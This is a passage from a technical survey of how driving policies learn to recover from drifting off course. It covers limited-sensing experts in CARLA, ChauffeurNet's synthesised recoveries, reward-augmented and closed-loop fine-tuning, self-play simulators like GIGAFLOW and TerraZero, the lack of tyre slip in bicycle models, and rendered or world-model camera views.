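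Suppose a pulse has pushed the car half a metre to the right, next to a parked van. In nine out of ten such recordings, the expert steers back at normal speed. In the tenth, a pedestrian is standing behind the van, and the expert brakes fully because it reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator. The camera image is the same in all ten. A policy trained with a squared loss learns to brake at 10 per cent. With the absolute difference as the loss, which both Codevilla's 2019 study and Prakash and colleagues used, the policy minimises its loss by not braking. A careful driver who could not see behind the van would slow down every time, but none of the recordings show this behaviour.

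The expert's exact knowledge causes a related problem even when everything is visible. The expert knows an oncoming car's speed precisely and can return to its lane with 2 metres to spare. If the learner misjudges a speed of 10 metres per second by a tenth, its estimate of the car's position is off by 3 metres after three seconds, and the same manoeuvre ends in a crash. More noise or more rounds of DAgger would only add more labels that depend on the expert's exact knowledge.

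*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this hurts performance in CARLA by changing the expert while keeping the learner and the amount of data fixed. The modified expert ignores pedestrians and cars outside the learner's view. It slows down in the dark and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby visible hazards without relying on exact predictions of their movement, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic.

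They then changed how the learner receives its route. It had been steering towards a single target point on the route ahead, which entered the network at a late stage. They moved this input to an earlier stage and later supplied three points instead of one. The scores below multiply the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, with a maximum of 100. Longest6 routes are about 2 kilometres long and Bench2Drive routes about 150 metres.

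| Version, each including the changes above it | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Each score is the average of three trained networks. The old and new experts both score 73 on the longer routes, so the gain of 11.5 points came from examples that were easier to follow. The last change on the longer routes is within the variation between networks.

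The same argument should apply to skids if the expert reads the road's friction from the simulator and the learner has only a camera, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only ordinary traffic.

### A beacon that brings the car back

A policy that always steers towards a target point on the route will return to the route after drifting, even if no demonstration contains a recovery. Nguyen and colleagues found that weakening this tendency reduced infractions overall but increased departures from the route, because the car no longer returned to it as quickly. Some of the older system's apparent skill at recovery therefore came from steering towards the next point.

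That kind of recovery can be dangerous. In the older network, the target point influenced the steering but not the speed. The speed suited the steering on the route, where all the training data came from. Off the route, the car steered hard towards the point at a speed that didn't take the steering into account, and when the point lay in the next lane, it ignored obstacles on the way.

Using more sensors and a larger, 73-hour dataset, their best system scored 62 on the longer routes. It completed 87 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 97 per cent for the expert. They attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and the policy's inability to recover once it leaves the route. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they leave DAgger and reinforcement learning to future work.

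### Returns that no demonstration showed

Kieto's policy seems to contradict much of this. It learned from 448 half-minute recordings, about 3.3 hours in all, in which the only disturbance was a starting offset of at most 25 centimetres and 3 degrees. Yet Kieto saw the policy leave the lane, or even the road, then steer back into its lane and carry on. Kieto also built a generator of recovery examples, but it produced its data a week after the policy was finished, so none was used in training.

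These observations did not come from a controlled test. Kieto did not measure how often the car left the road, how far it went or how often it failed to return, and does not claim that the policy recovers reliably.

The policy also had much stronger guidance back to the lane than a target point provides. At every step it received 25 points along the centre of the lane, 2 metres apart, which the simulator calculated from the car's true position. Even when the car was on the grass, these points gave the direction and distance of the lane. They also appeared as coloured markers in the camera images. The small corrections at the start of each recording could teach the policy to steer towards the points, and the same rule would work from several metres away. If so, the policy would lose its ability to recover on a real road, where no simulator supplies the points. Kieto considers both the small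 corrections and the lane points possible explanations and proposes removing the points to find out.

The proposed recovery test would start the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane's centre, pointing straight ahead or turned 15 or 30 degrees to either side. That makes 30 starting positions, with offsets up to 12 times as large as in the training data. The car counts as having recovered if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets within half a metre of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction and stays within both limits for a second. Kieto would run the test on policies trained with no disturbance at the start, with the present disturbance, and with deliberate recovery examples, and compare how far out each can start and still recover.

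The test would be more informative if the autopilot that supplied the demonstrations also took it. At the training speed of 18 miles per hour, a car that starts 3 metres out and points 30 degrees farther out would move another 3 metres sideways before straightening up, if it corners at 0.3 g. On a narrow street it might hit a wall no matter who was driving. The tyres still grip in all 30 starts, so the test would cover offsets and road departures but not skids.

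### Familiar driving in unfamiliar scenes

Noise puts the car in an unusual position in a familiar scene. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests the opposite case, a car driving normally in a new scene. It uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something missing from the standard simulator, such as an animal crossing the road or a wall across it.

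All seven learned systems did worse on the altered routes than on the matching normal ones, with success rates falling by an average of 22.8 per cent. For the four strongest systems, a score combining driving quality and success fell most, by 54 per cent, in scenarios that required an unfamiliar behaviour. It fell by only 7 per cent where they had to slow down for something that looked new. All four dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall with a photograph of a road on it blocked the way. One of them drove into the wall even though its laser scanner had measured the distance to it.

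Better perception alone would not have prevented this. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, but its success rate still fell by 32 per cent, the largest drop of the seven. Its score on one type of roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had learned to change lanes for cones, and a blocked lane alone did not make it do so. A rule-based expert succeeded on 95 per cent of the altered routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover them, so this result shows only that the routes can be completed.

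In unfamiliar situations, the learned systems usually kept following the lane when they should have stopped or waited. They could already stop for cars and traffic lights, but failed to do so when the road was blocked. A first skid is harder for a policy to handle, because the situation is new and the policy hasn't learned the necessary manoeuvre either.

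## Replayed traffic with altered trajectories, rewards and self-play

Log replay takes its traffic from real recordings, whereas the other cars in CARLA follow rules that programmers wrote. Software reduces a recording to a map with a moving box for every car, cyclist and pedestrian, then plays it back while the learner drives one of the cars. Researchers have used such scenes to study small offsets, road departures and collisions, but not skids, which most of these simulators cannot reproduce.

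### When the other cars do not react

In plain replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the learner does. If the learner drives 2 metres per second slower than the recorded driver did, a car 10 metres behind runs into it after five seconds, and the simulator counts a crash that a real driver would have avoided by braking. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, the replayed car slows down every time, and training may teach the learner that pushing in always works.

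Cars that enter the recording late can appear on top of a learner that has strayed from the recorded path. To prevent this, the simulator in *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi, adds a late car only if the learner is within 5 metres of the recorded driver's position and 20 degrees of their heading, and only if the new car would not hit anything.

Many simulators control the other cars with a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The recorded driver's path then no longer fits the traffic, because the driver was responding to cars that behaved differently. nuPlan, a widely used collection of 15-second tests built from recordings, scores driving from 0 to 100. On its standard set, the same recorded human path scores 93.5 when the other cars replay their recorded movements and 80.3 when they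 follow the IDM.

### A recorded path, pushed aside

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo trained a network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. The network receives top-down drawings of an 80-metre square that show the road, the traffic lights, the intended route, other road users as boxes, and the car's own past positions. It predicts the car's path for the next two seconds, and a separate controller follows that path.

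Plain cloning was not good enough even with this much data. The car got stuck behind vehicles parked on narrow streets, or hit them. Bansal and colleagues therefore made artificial recoveries from the recordings:

1. They take a recorded stretch of driving with the car's current position near its middle.
2. They move that position by up to half a metre in each direction and turn the car by up to 60 degrees.
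3. They fit a smooth curve through the recorded start, the displaced position and the recorded end.
4. They redraw the scene from the displaced position and train the network to predict the rest of the curve.

The network learns to copy only the return to the path, because the departure has already happened when its prediction begins. Redrawing a map also avoids the distortion in NVIDIA's shifted camera images, which made lamp posts appear to lean. Each altered example has a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network does not learn to swerve.

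Some of these returns would be impossible at speed. If a car points 60 degrees off its lane and straightens up along a curve with a radius of 10 metres, it moves 5 metres sideways. At 10 metres per second, that curve requires about 1 g of lateral acceleration, which is roughly the limit of grip on a dry road. Bansal and colleagues discard curves that bend too sharply, but they check only the curvature, even though doubling the speed quadruples the grip a curve requires.

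### Learning from paths that hit things

The altered paths sometimes run into another car or over a kerb, and Bansal and colleagues keep those on purpose. They add a loss for predicted collisions,

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) O(x, y)

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and O(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 if not. If the network puts a probability of 0.5 on 100 pixels of a parked van, the sum is 50. A similar loss covers pixels outside the road.

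On unaltered recordings, these losses soon stop providing a useful training signal. The expert never hit the van, so a network that predicts the expert's path well has an overlap close to zero. The altered examples keep the losses useful throughout training without requiring the learner to drive.

They also create a contradiction when the altered path goes through the van, because following that path lowers the imitation loss but raises the collision loss. Bansal and colleagues resolve this with imitation dropout, which switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

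They also hide the car's past positions in half of the examples to prevent the copycat problem. A network that always receives these positions can learn to stop at a stop sign only when they show the car already slowing down. When that network drives on its own, it never starts to slow down, so it drives past every sign. In November 2026, KE:SAI still named the copycat problem as one of two key challenges in training driving policies.

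### What each ingredient added

Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the network and tested them in simulation. In one test, the car approached a bend from 20 starts that varied in speed, offset from the lane's centre and error in heading. In another, it had to pass a parked car, also from 20 starts.

| Version, each including the altered paths except the first | Recovery from a displaced start | Passing a parked car |
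|---|---|---|
| Cloning with past positions sometimes hidden | Never | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck |
| Altered paths only | At the lower speeds | Hits it about half the time |
| Collision and off-road losses added | At the lower speeds | Hits it about half the time |
| Same losses, imitation at half weight | Always | Hits it about half the time |
| Same losses, imitation dropout | Always | Hits it 10% of the time |

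The first row shows the effect of missing recoveries. After training on sixty days of good driving, the network did not return to its lane from any of the 20 starts. Adding altered paths alone was enough at low speed. For the parked car, results improved little until the team combined all the ingredients with imitation dropout. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable because the car started too fast and too close.

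A third test put a slower car ahead. Some versions braked to a standstill and stayed there. When the difference in speed was greatest, most could not stop in time. Here the version with imitation at half weight did better than the one with dropout, which twice tried to swerve around the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. A loss that penalizes overlap teaches a car to avoid obstacles, but it can also make the car swerve too aggressively.

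Each test used only twenty starts, and each version seems to be a single trained network, but recovery ranged from never to always, a difference too large for these limits to matter much. The best version also predicted the human's path on ordinary recordings less accurately than plain cloning did, so anyone choosing by an open-loop test would have picked the wrong version. Bansal and colleagues then ran the best version on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs, though they don't report how many times it failed.

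### Reward where the recordings run out

The collision loss judges one predicted path at a time. It does not measure where the car ends up after following many of them. Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo addressed this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) by adding reinforcement learning. Their method is BC-SAC, which came second in Lee and Kong's later test on skids. It adjusts the policy π to maximise

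E[Q(s, a) + αH] + λ E_D[log π(a_d | s)]

The first average is over states in which the learner practises. As in ordinary SAC, it adds a bonus for randomness, αH, to the critic's estimate Q(s, a). The second average is over the recordings D and grows as the policy makes the driver's action a_d more probable. The number λ sets the balance between reward and imitation. The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road.

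Where drivers have often been, both averages influence the policy. In a state that no driver ever reached, the second average contains no examples, so only the reward influences the policy. If the car has drifted to the kerb, the critic can learn that keeping the wheel steady leads to a penalty and steering back does not. With cloning alone, the car's response would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. The recordings are still useful elsewhere, because there are many ways to avoid a crash, including standing still in the road, and only the recordings show which of them resemble normal driving.

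The team trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes. In the hardest group, BC-SAC had over 38 per cent fewer collisions and road departures than imitation alone, which still leaves about six in ten of those failures. The reward helped most where there were the fewest recorded examples, which fits the explanation.

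Fixing λ in advance works if the demonstrations are good, as they mostly are in ordinary traffic. In the skids Lee and Kong studied, a fixed λ also pulled the policy towards the driver's mistakes.

### Staying close enough to use the labels

A learner can also be trained on its own states without a reward. In DAgger, an expert labels each of these states with the action to take, but the driver in an old recording can't provide new labels. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) gets labels from the recording itself by always keeping the learner close to it.

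Their policies control simulated traffic. Like a language model choosing the next word, such a policy picks each car's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary and gives every movement a probability. Plain cloning trains it only in recorded states, so its cars drift once they drive themselves. The remedy is called CAT-K, for "closest among top K":

1. From the car's present position, the policy ranks the possible movements.
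2. Among the K most likely, the software picks the one that ends nearest to where the recorded car went.
3. The simulated car makes that movement and usually ends up slightly off the recorded path.
4. The label for the new position is the movement that would bring it closest to the next recorded position.

Suppose the policy's three most probable movements would leave the car 40 centimetres left of the recorded position, 10 centimetres right of it and 90 centimetres right of it. With K = 3, the car takes the second, which is the closest. From there, the best label is a movement slightly to the left, a small recovery that the human driver never made.

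With K = 1, the car does what the policy prefers. If the policy turns left at a junction where the recorded driver turned right, the movement nearest to the recorded path soon becomes nonsensical, such as a swerve across the oncoming lane. If K covers the whole vocabulary, the car follows the recording almost exactly, and training hardly differs from cloning. With an intermediate K, the car makes errors that the policy is likely to make, but only small ones.

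After this training, a model with 7 million adjustable numbers outperformed one with 102 million from the same family. It took first place on the leaderboard of Waymo's contest for realistic simulated traffic, without reinforcement learning. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that with CAT-K, vehicles' collision rate fell from 17 to 6 per cent and their rate of leaving the road from 13 to 9 per cent. These large gains came from recordings alone, but they come from states close to the recorded path, so they do not show that the cars could return from far outside it.

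### Driving without human examples

All the methods so far start with recordings of human drivers and then make up for what the recordings lack. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used no recordings. They built GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which one policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all of their experience at once. This is self-play, the method programs have used to learn board games by playing against copies of themselves.

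A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000. The maps are distorted versions of eight artificial road networks with 136 kilometres of lanes in total.

The policy then beat the best specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and a third benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, without training on any of them. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The team traced nine to faulty starting conditions or sensor noise, such as another car appearing inside the policy's own. They traced four to pedestrians who walked into the policy's car without reacting, and two to other vehicles running a red light. If the team is right, collision counts on nuPlan can barely distinguish between good policies.

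In GIGAFLOW, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulation. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because the team reduced the random noise in the simulated cars' motion, set every car to put safety first, and used copies of the same policy for all the other drivers.

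### Practice on harder streets

Wu and colleagues at the software company Applied Intuition built TerraZero, a simulator with obstacles that GIGAFLOW lacked. It fills real road maps with crashed cars, roadworks, parked vehicles and pedestrians who cross between junctions. The maps come from recordings of real driving, but TerraZero doesn't use the recorded driving as demonstrations.

The resulting policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's standard set with reacting traffic, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW and 85.4 for the best purely imitation-trained policy in the comparison. Its lead was much larger on InterPlan, which rewrites nuPlan scenes to include accidents, roadworks and jaywalkers. It scored 70.9 there, compared with 37.0 for the best pure imitator and 63.7 for the best earlier planner of any kind. Wu and colleagues attribute this to practice on similar scenes. That is likely, since another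 reinforcement learner in the same comparison scored only 42.1, but they did not test it by training a version without the added obstacles.

*Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open version of GIGAFLOW that anyone can retrain. It needs one graphics processor instead of the original's eight, trains only on CARLA's maps, and matches the benchmark results of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero. Outsiders can now change the starting states or the reward and measure the effect on recovery, which they could not do with the companies' closed systems.

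### Where the bad moments come from

Without recordings, a learner has to get into trouble before it can learn to get out. Early in training, this happens without intervention. GIGAFLOW's cars still drove out of their lanes and crashed after 100 million training steps. As the cars improve, they rarely get into trouble on their own, so the designers have to keep creating difficult situations for them.

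GIGAFLOW creates some recovery situations by placing cars on the road at random positions and orientations, so a drive can begin with the car pointing across its lane. It also adds noise to the cars' motion, which serves the same purpose as the steering pulses in CARLA. TerraZero's cars start along a lane at low speed, and more of their difficult situations come from the traffic around them.

Both simulators deliberately vary how cars drive by giving each one its own reward weights. In TerraZero, the basic penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, so some cars have little incentive to avoid one. In GIGAFLOW, some cars run red lights and a very small number drive against the flow of traffic. Each car receives its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so it has to cope with other cars without advance information about how they drive.

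Xiaomi's simulator also simulates emergency braking. It selects 3 per cent of the vehicles ahead, and each of these has a 5 per cent chance of braking at every step, with five steps a second. A selected vehicle therefore has a 23 per cent chance of braking within the first second and is almost certain to brake during a 22-second run. It slows at up to 10 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road.

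Finally, GIGAFLOW filters its training steps by advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic predicted. On a straight, empty road the advantage is close to zero, because the outcome is easy to predict. GIGAFLOW discards up to 80 per cent of the steps, those with advantages closest to zero. If one step in 1,000 belongs to a recovery and all of those survive the filter, their share can rise to about one in 200. This eases a problem with cloning, where a few seconds of recovery have little weight among thousands of hours of driving.

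The practice does seem to produce recoveries. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a camera-based policy trained by self-play starts near the edge of the road, slows down and steers back, while a cloned policy drifts off. But the simulator's rules limit what a policy can practise. Xiaomi's simulator ends a run as soon as the car leaves the road, so its policy learns to stay on the road but never practises driving back from the verge.

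### Beating the recorded human

In Xiaomi's system, the teacher, DriveRL, is a small policy that receives the exact positions of everything around it. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes that start from nuPlan recordings. Training ran nearly 200,000 scenes at once and covered roughly 330 years of driving in 21 hours. The student, DriveZero, drives from camera images and learns by copying the teacher.

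The teacher can also look ahead by sampling up to 64 possible actions, simulating the next second after each, and adding the critic's estimate of what follows. It changes its first choice only if another action is clearly better. This search raises its mean score over six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The table groups the six tests by how the other cars behave and gives the average for each group.

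| Driver | Other cars replayed | Other cars follow the IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| DriveRL | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| DriveRL with search | 94.2 | 92.9 |

The human's mean over all six is 83.1, more than ten points below DriveRL with search, but most of that gap comes from the right-hand column, where the human's path stays fixed while the traffic changes. In the left-hand column, where the human drove in the same traffic, DriveRL with search leads by three points, and by five on the harder scenes.

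The student's results give some support to keeping demonstrations. On NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans, a small version of the student scored 93.9 after copying human paths and 93.6 after copying the teacher's. The teacher-trained version beat the human-trained one, with 94.4, only when the team also had the teacher drive each scene towards other destinations. A human recording cannot supply these extra paths, because the driver took only one route. The teacher's advantage therefore came more from providing them than from driving better.

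Even when the expert has practised recoveries, the student needs examples of the states to recover from. This student also learned from images taken on the human's path, which left out its own off-course states. The full-size version scored 60.8 on tests that start the car in displaced positions. After the team added 237,000 simulated scenes from outside the normal range, it scored 69.1, while its score from ordinary starts fell slightly, from 84.1 to 82.3.

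Xiaomi has also run a version of the teacher on a small fleet of real cars, using positions from the cars' own perception software. The company describes a drive on a crowded city street but does not report the number of interventions.

### What the reward leaves out

A policy trained on reward does what the reward pays for. At each step, DriveRL receives

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂…q₆/110)

where h is the penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, d is 1 if the run has ended in failure and 0 otherwise, g is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal, and the six q's score such things as comfort, lane position and distance from danger, each from 0 to 1. Multiplying them means that a car cannot make up for one bad score with five good ones. If all six are 0.9, the product is only 0.53. A run has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns 1 point in total, and a single collision cancels it.

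DriveRL receives the state of the traffic lights, but the version with the record score had no penalty for running red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's team added such a penalty. Violations fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. The nuPlan score, which does not count these violations, fell by between 1.2 and 3.1 points on all six tests.

Designers have to foresee such gaps one by one. In TerraZero, a car gets its bonus only if it reaches the goal at less than 3 metres per second, because otherwise it could earn the bonus by racing through. Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, reports in *openpilot 0.11* that policies in hand-coded simulators learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Demonstrations guard against some of these problems because they show human drivers following rules that designers may have forgotten to specify,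 such as stopping at red lights.

### Driving that people can predict

Self-play also does not push a policy toward human customs. If two cars meet at a narrow gap, any rule about who goes first works as long as both follow it, so copies of one policy can converge on a rule that no human driver knows. GIGAFLOW's varied driving styles and TerraZero's rule-controlled cars make such a rule harder to reach, because the other cars may not drive as the policy does, but they do not teach the policy what people expect.

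Waymo's contest measures part of the difference by comparing simulated traffic with recordings on speed, spacing, position on the road and other features. For vehicles, Wu and colleagues give realism scores of 0.740 for TerraZero, which is self-taught, and 0.766 for CAT-K, which learned from people. The closest of TerraZero's simulated paths was on average 6.1 metres from the recorded one, compared with 1.5 metres for CAT-K. But TerraZero's cars collided in 0.6 per cent of cases, a tenth of CAT-K's rate.

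How much this matters depends on who else is on the road. In several scenes that Xiaomi publishes, the human driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead looks clear, while the student drives on and earns points for progress. This may be better driving, or the human may have been giving way to someone in a way the score does not measure. nuPlan cannot show which, because its other vehicles follow the IDM. Adding self-play raised Xiaomi's score by only 0.1, but the team still uses it for its real cars because it expects real drivers to react in ways the IDM does not.

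Self-play can be combined with human demonstrations. *DriveZero* cites SPICED, a method that adds a small amount of human driving to self-play to keep the policy close to human conventions. The policy would then practice recovery mostly in simulation and rely on human data for the conventions, which people demonstrate well.

### Cars that cannot slide

None of this practice covers a spin, for a reason that lies in the simulated cars. DriveRL trains with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels always roll exactly where they point. Its yaw rate is

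r = V tan(δ)/L

where V is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. At 20 metres per second, with the wheels turned 10 degrees and the axles 3.09 metres apart, the simulated car rotates at 65 degrees per second. Its sideways acceleration is 2.3 g. A real car on a dry road has about 1 g of grip and would slide long before that, but the simulated one simply goes round.

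In a real slide, the yaw rate depends on the forces at the front and rear tyres, so the car can rotate faster than the steering alone would produce. The formula calculates yaw rate only from speed and steering, so the rotation stops as soon as the driver straightens the wheels. The simulator therefore cannot produce a spin or a reason to counter-steer, however many kilometres of practice are added.

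Wu and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW also uses a single bicycle model for everything from lorries to pedestrians. Their own simulator uses a bicycle model for cars and adds cornering forces at the tyres only for trucks. Even a truck could spin only if those forces stopped growing at large slip angles, and *TerraZero* does not specify whether they do. Wu and colleagues vary how strongly each car responds to steering and throttle, by up to half in either direction, but this does not reduce the car's grip. They list tyre friction among the differences between simulation and reality that such variation does not address.

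The recording-based methods have a similar limit in handling skids. CAT-K's vocabulary of movements comes from recorded traffic, in which cars rarely slide. ChauffeurNet predicts a path and leaves the steering to a controller, so the controller would have to handle a skid. The method also assumes that the car can follow its altered paths.

Adding a tyre model to a simulator of this kind would not be hard, since the equations for sideslip and yaw rate take little computing. But the simulator and the policies would need other changes too. TerraZero can give its policy the car's yaw rate and sideways speed, but both inputs are off by default, and without them the policy could not directly detect a slide. The simulator would have to vary friction and let a run continue after the car had left its lane. The policy would also have to choose actions more often. DriveRL chooses an action five times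 a second, and in the earlier example of a slide, an error grows by half between choices.

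## Generated camera views and the driving systems trained on them

In GIGAFLOW and similar simulators, a policy receives the positions of other road users as numbers. A policy that drives by camera needs pictures, and the recording car took pictures only along its own path. If the policy drifts a metre to the left of that path, engineers need the view from there and a label for what the policy should do next.

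Pomerleau and NVIDIA shifted the recorded image, which works over short distances but distorts anything that stands upright. Newer systems either rebuild the recorded street in 3D or use a learned model to predict the camera images. Researchers have used these systems to train driving models to recover from small offsets, and to reduce road departures and collisions. None of the experiments below starts the car in a skid or counts skids.

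### Rebuilding a street from its recording

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, the Gaussians. *World Engine* (2026) uses it as follows:

1. The recording car photographs a street from many positions as it drives past, and its laser scanner measures distances.
2. Software fills the scene with Gaussians. Each has a position, size, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction.
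3. The software draws the Gaussians from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real photograph, and adjusts them until the two match.
4. It keeps each vehicle's Gaussians separate from the background, so that engineers can move or remove the vehicle.
5. For a new view, it draws the same Gaussians from a different position.

Many Gaussians can overlap in one pixel. If the software numbers them from the nearest, the pixel's colour is

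colour = Σᵢ cᵢαᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th Gaussian and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60 and 20 per cent of the colour, which leaves 20 per cent for whatever is behind them. A lamp post stays upright in the new view because its Gaussians are stacked at the right distance from the camera. The far side of a parked van is harder, since no camera saw it, and errors increase as the new position gets farther from the recorded path.

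### Two ways back to the lane

A rendered picture comes without a label. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, compared two ways of making one, using about 100,000 recorded scenes:

1. They replace the recorded path with another that ends up to 2 metres to the side, up to 20 metres ahead or behind, and at most 20 degrees off in heading. They discard paths that hit something or leave the road.
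2. A simulated car follows the new path, while the other cars react to it by the Intelligent Driver Model.
3. From the end of that path, a "pseudo-expert" supplies the next stretch of driving.
4. The software renders the camera views, and the policy learns to predict the second stretch from views of the first.

One pseudo-expert searches a collection of human paths for one that fits the car's current speed and heading and ends near the recorded driver's later position. The other, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, receives the exact positions of all the cars and may find a way to continue that doesn't return to the recorded path.

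The test was a difficult two-stage version of NAVSIM. A policy plans first from 244 real recordings, then from 4,164 rendered views of nearby positions. The score combines both stages and is out of 100. The last two columns show how well the second-stage plans stayed on the drivable area, also out of 100.

| Policy | Score, real data only | Score, rendered data added | Drivable area, real data only | Drivable area, rendered data added |
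|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, predicts one path | 24.4 | 30.2 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| DiffusionDrive, generates varied paths | 27.5 | 32.6 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| GTRS-Dense (smaller), scores candidate paths | 38.3 | 46.9 | 88.6 | 92.7 |
| GTRS-Dense (larger) | 41.9 | 48.0 | 90.5 | 94.3 |

The best camera policy came close to the 51.3 scored by PDM-Closed, a planner with perfect information. LTF and DiffusionDrive improved mainly by colliding less and keeping their lanes better, but they did not get better at staying on the road from displaced starts. Some of the second-stage gain may come from training on images from a similar renderer, but not all of it can, because scores on real photographs also rose, by 0.8 to 5.3 points.

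The planner's labels worked better than the human paths once there was enough data. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because a pseudo-expert that always returns to the same recording adds little variety. LTF stopped improving when it had as much rendered data as real data, probably because it can predict only one path, which has to be a compromise when similar scenes have different labels. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several good paths, kept improving.

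GTRS-Dense did about as well in rendered scenes when trained only on a score for each candidate path, without the pseudo-expert's path. Whether the other cars reacted had a small effect. The two versions scored 44.4 and 46.7 with 120,000 scenes in which the other cars reacted, and 43.7 and 45.6 with 141,000 scenes in which they did not.

### Boxes instead of photographs

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAP* that training does not need realistic pictures. They draw each vehicle as a coloured box and the road as simple shapes on a black background, so they don't need to reconstruct the street in 3D. They also train the image network to produce similar internal features for a photograph and a drawing of the same scene, so that the policy can apply what it learned from drawings to real images.

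The researchers create off-course examples by adding sideways and lengthwise offsets and random noise to the recorded path, then redrawing the scene. The paper's main text does not specify how they calculate the return.

To isolate the effect of these examples, they trained one policy on 85,000 real scenes and another on the same scenes plus 8,500 displaced ones. Both policies scored 92.5 on the original NAVSIM test, which starts every plan from the recorded position. On the two-stage test, adding the displaced scenes raised the score from 32.5 to 36.9.

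The advantage was smaller when the car had to drive whole routes. In a CARLA test of 220 routes, a small policy trained with RAP's data succeeded on 82 (37.3 per cent), compared with 79 (35.9 per cent) for iPad, the system whose planning method it adapts.

### Predicting the next picture

A world model generates camera views without reconstructing the street in 3D. It takes recent images and the car's next action or position, predicts the next image, adds that image to its inputs, and repeats. It can fill in places that no camera recorded, but it can also show things that weren't there, and its errors can build up from one image to the next.

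Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Latent Space Generative World Models*, showed at NVIDIA that recovery training does not even require a picture. Their world model predicts a list of 512 numbers that summarises the situation:

1. One network turns the camera images and recent history into the 512 numbers.
2. The policy chooses steering and acceleration from them.
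3. The world model predicts the next 512 numbers after that action.
4. At random steps, training continues from this prediction instead of from the recording, so the policy practises in states that the expert did not visit.
5. Training measures the gap between the prediction and the state computed from the recording. It then adjusts the policy, through the world model, to make the gap smaller.

The method therefore needs no recovery label, because an action that leads back towards the expert's states reduces the gap.

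The team trained on 50,000 clips of expert driving from CARLA, each 1.2 seconds long, for a total of just under 17 hours. In one town, the policy completed 80 per cent of routes without a crash, compared with 30 per cent for a cloned policy with the same structure. The cloned policy also lacked the random sampling of states. Adding it helped slightly, but the car still drifted and crashed, so most of the difference seems to come from the world model.

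Popov and colleagues also forced the steering to 30 degrees for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the published example, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while their policy finished the route. In other runs, their policy recovered after driving onto the pavement and into the oncoming lane. These are selected examples, reported without a success rate. The training clips lasted 1.2 seconds, so the policy can have practised only the beginning of such a recovery.

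### Worlds in which nothing goes wrong

A world model trained on good driving learns to associate acceleration with a clear road, because drivers in the recordings accelerate when the road ahead is clear. If an engineer then simulates the car accelerating towards a stationary lorry, the model may generate views in which the lorry moves out of the way or the car slows down instead. This bias matters for recovery because a policy trained in the simulation could learn that driving at lorries is harmless.

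Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, found that an earlier world model, Vista, did not follow a command to steer off the road. To fix this, they added bad driving from the CARLA simulator to the training data. They combined 4 million clips of ordinary driving video and 85,000 clips from NAVSIM with 88,000 from CARLA. Some of the CARLA clips show a competent driver, and others show a program that picks its steering and speed at random. The model learns what streets look like from the real video and what happens after a bad action from the simulated video.

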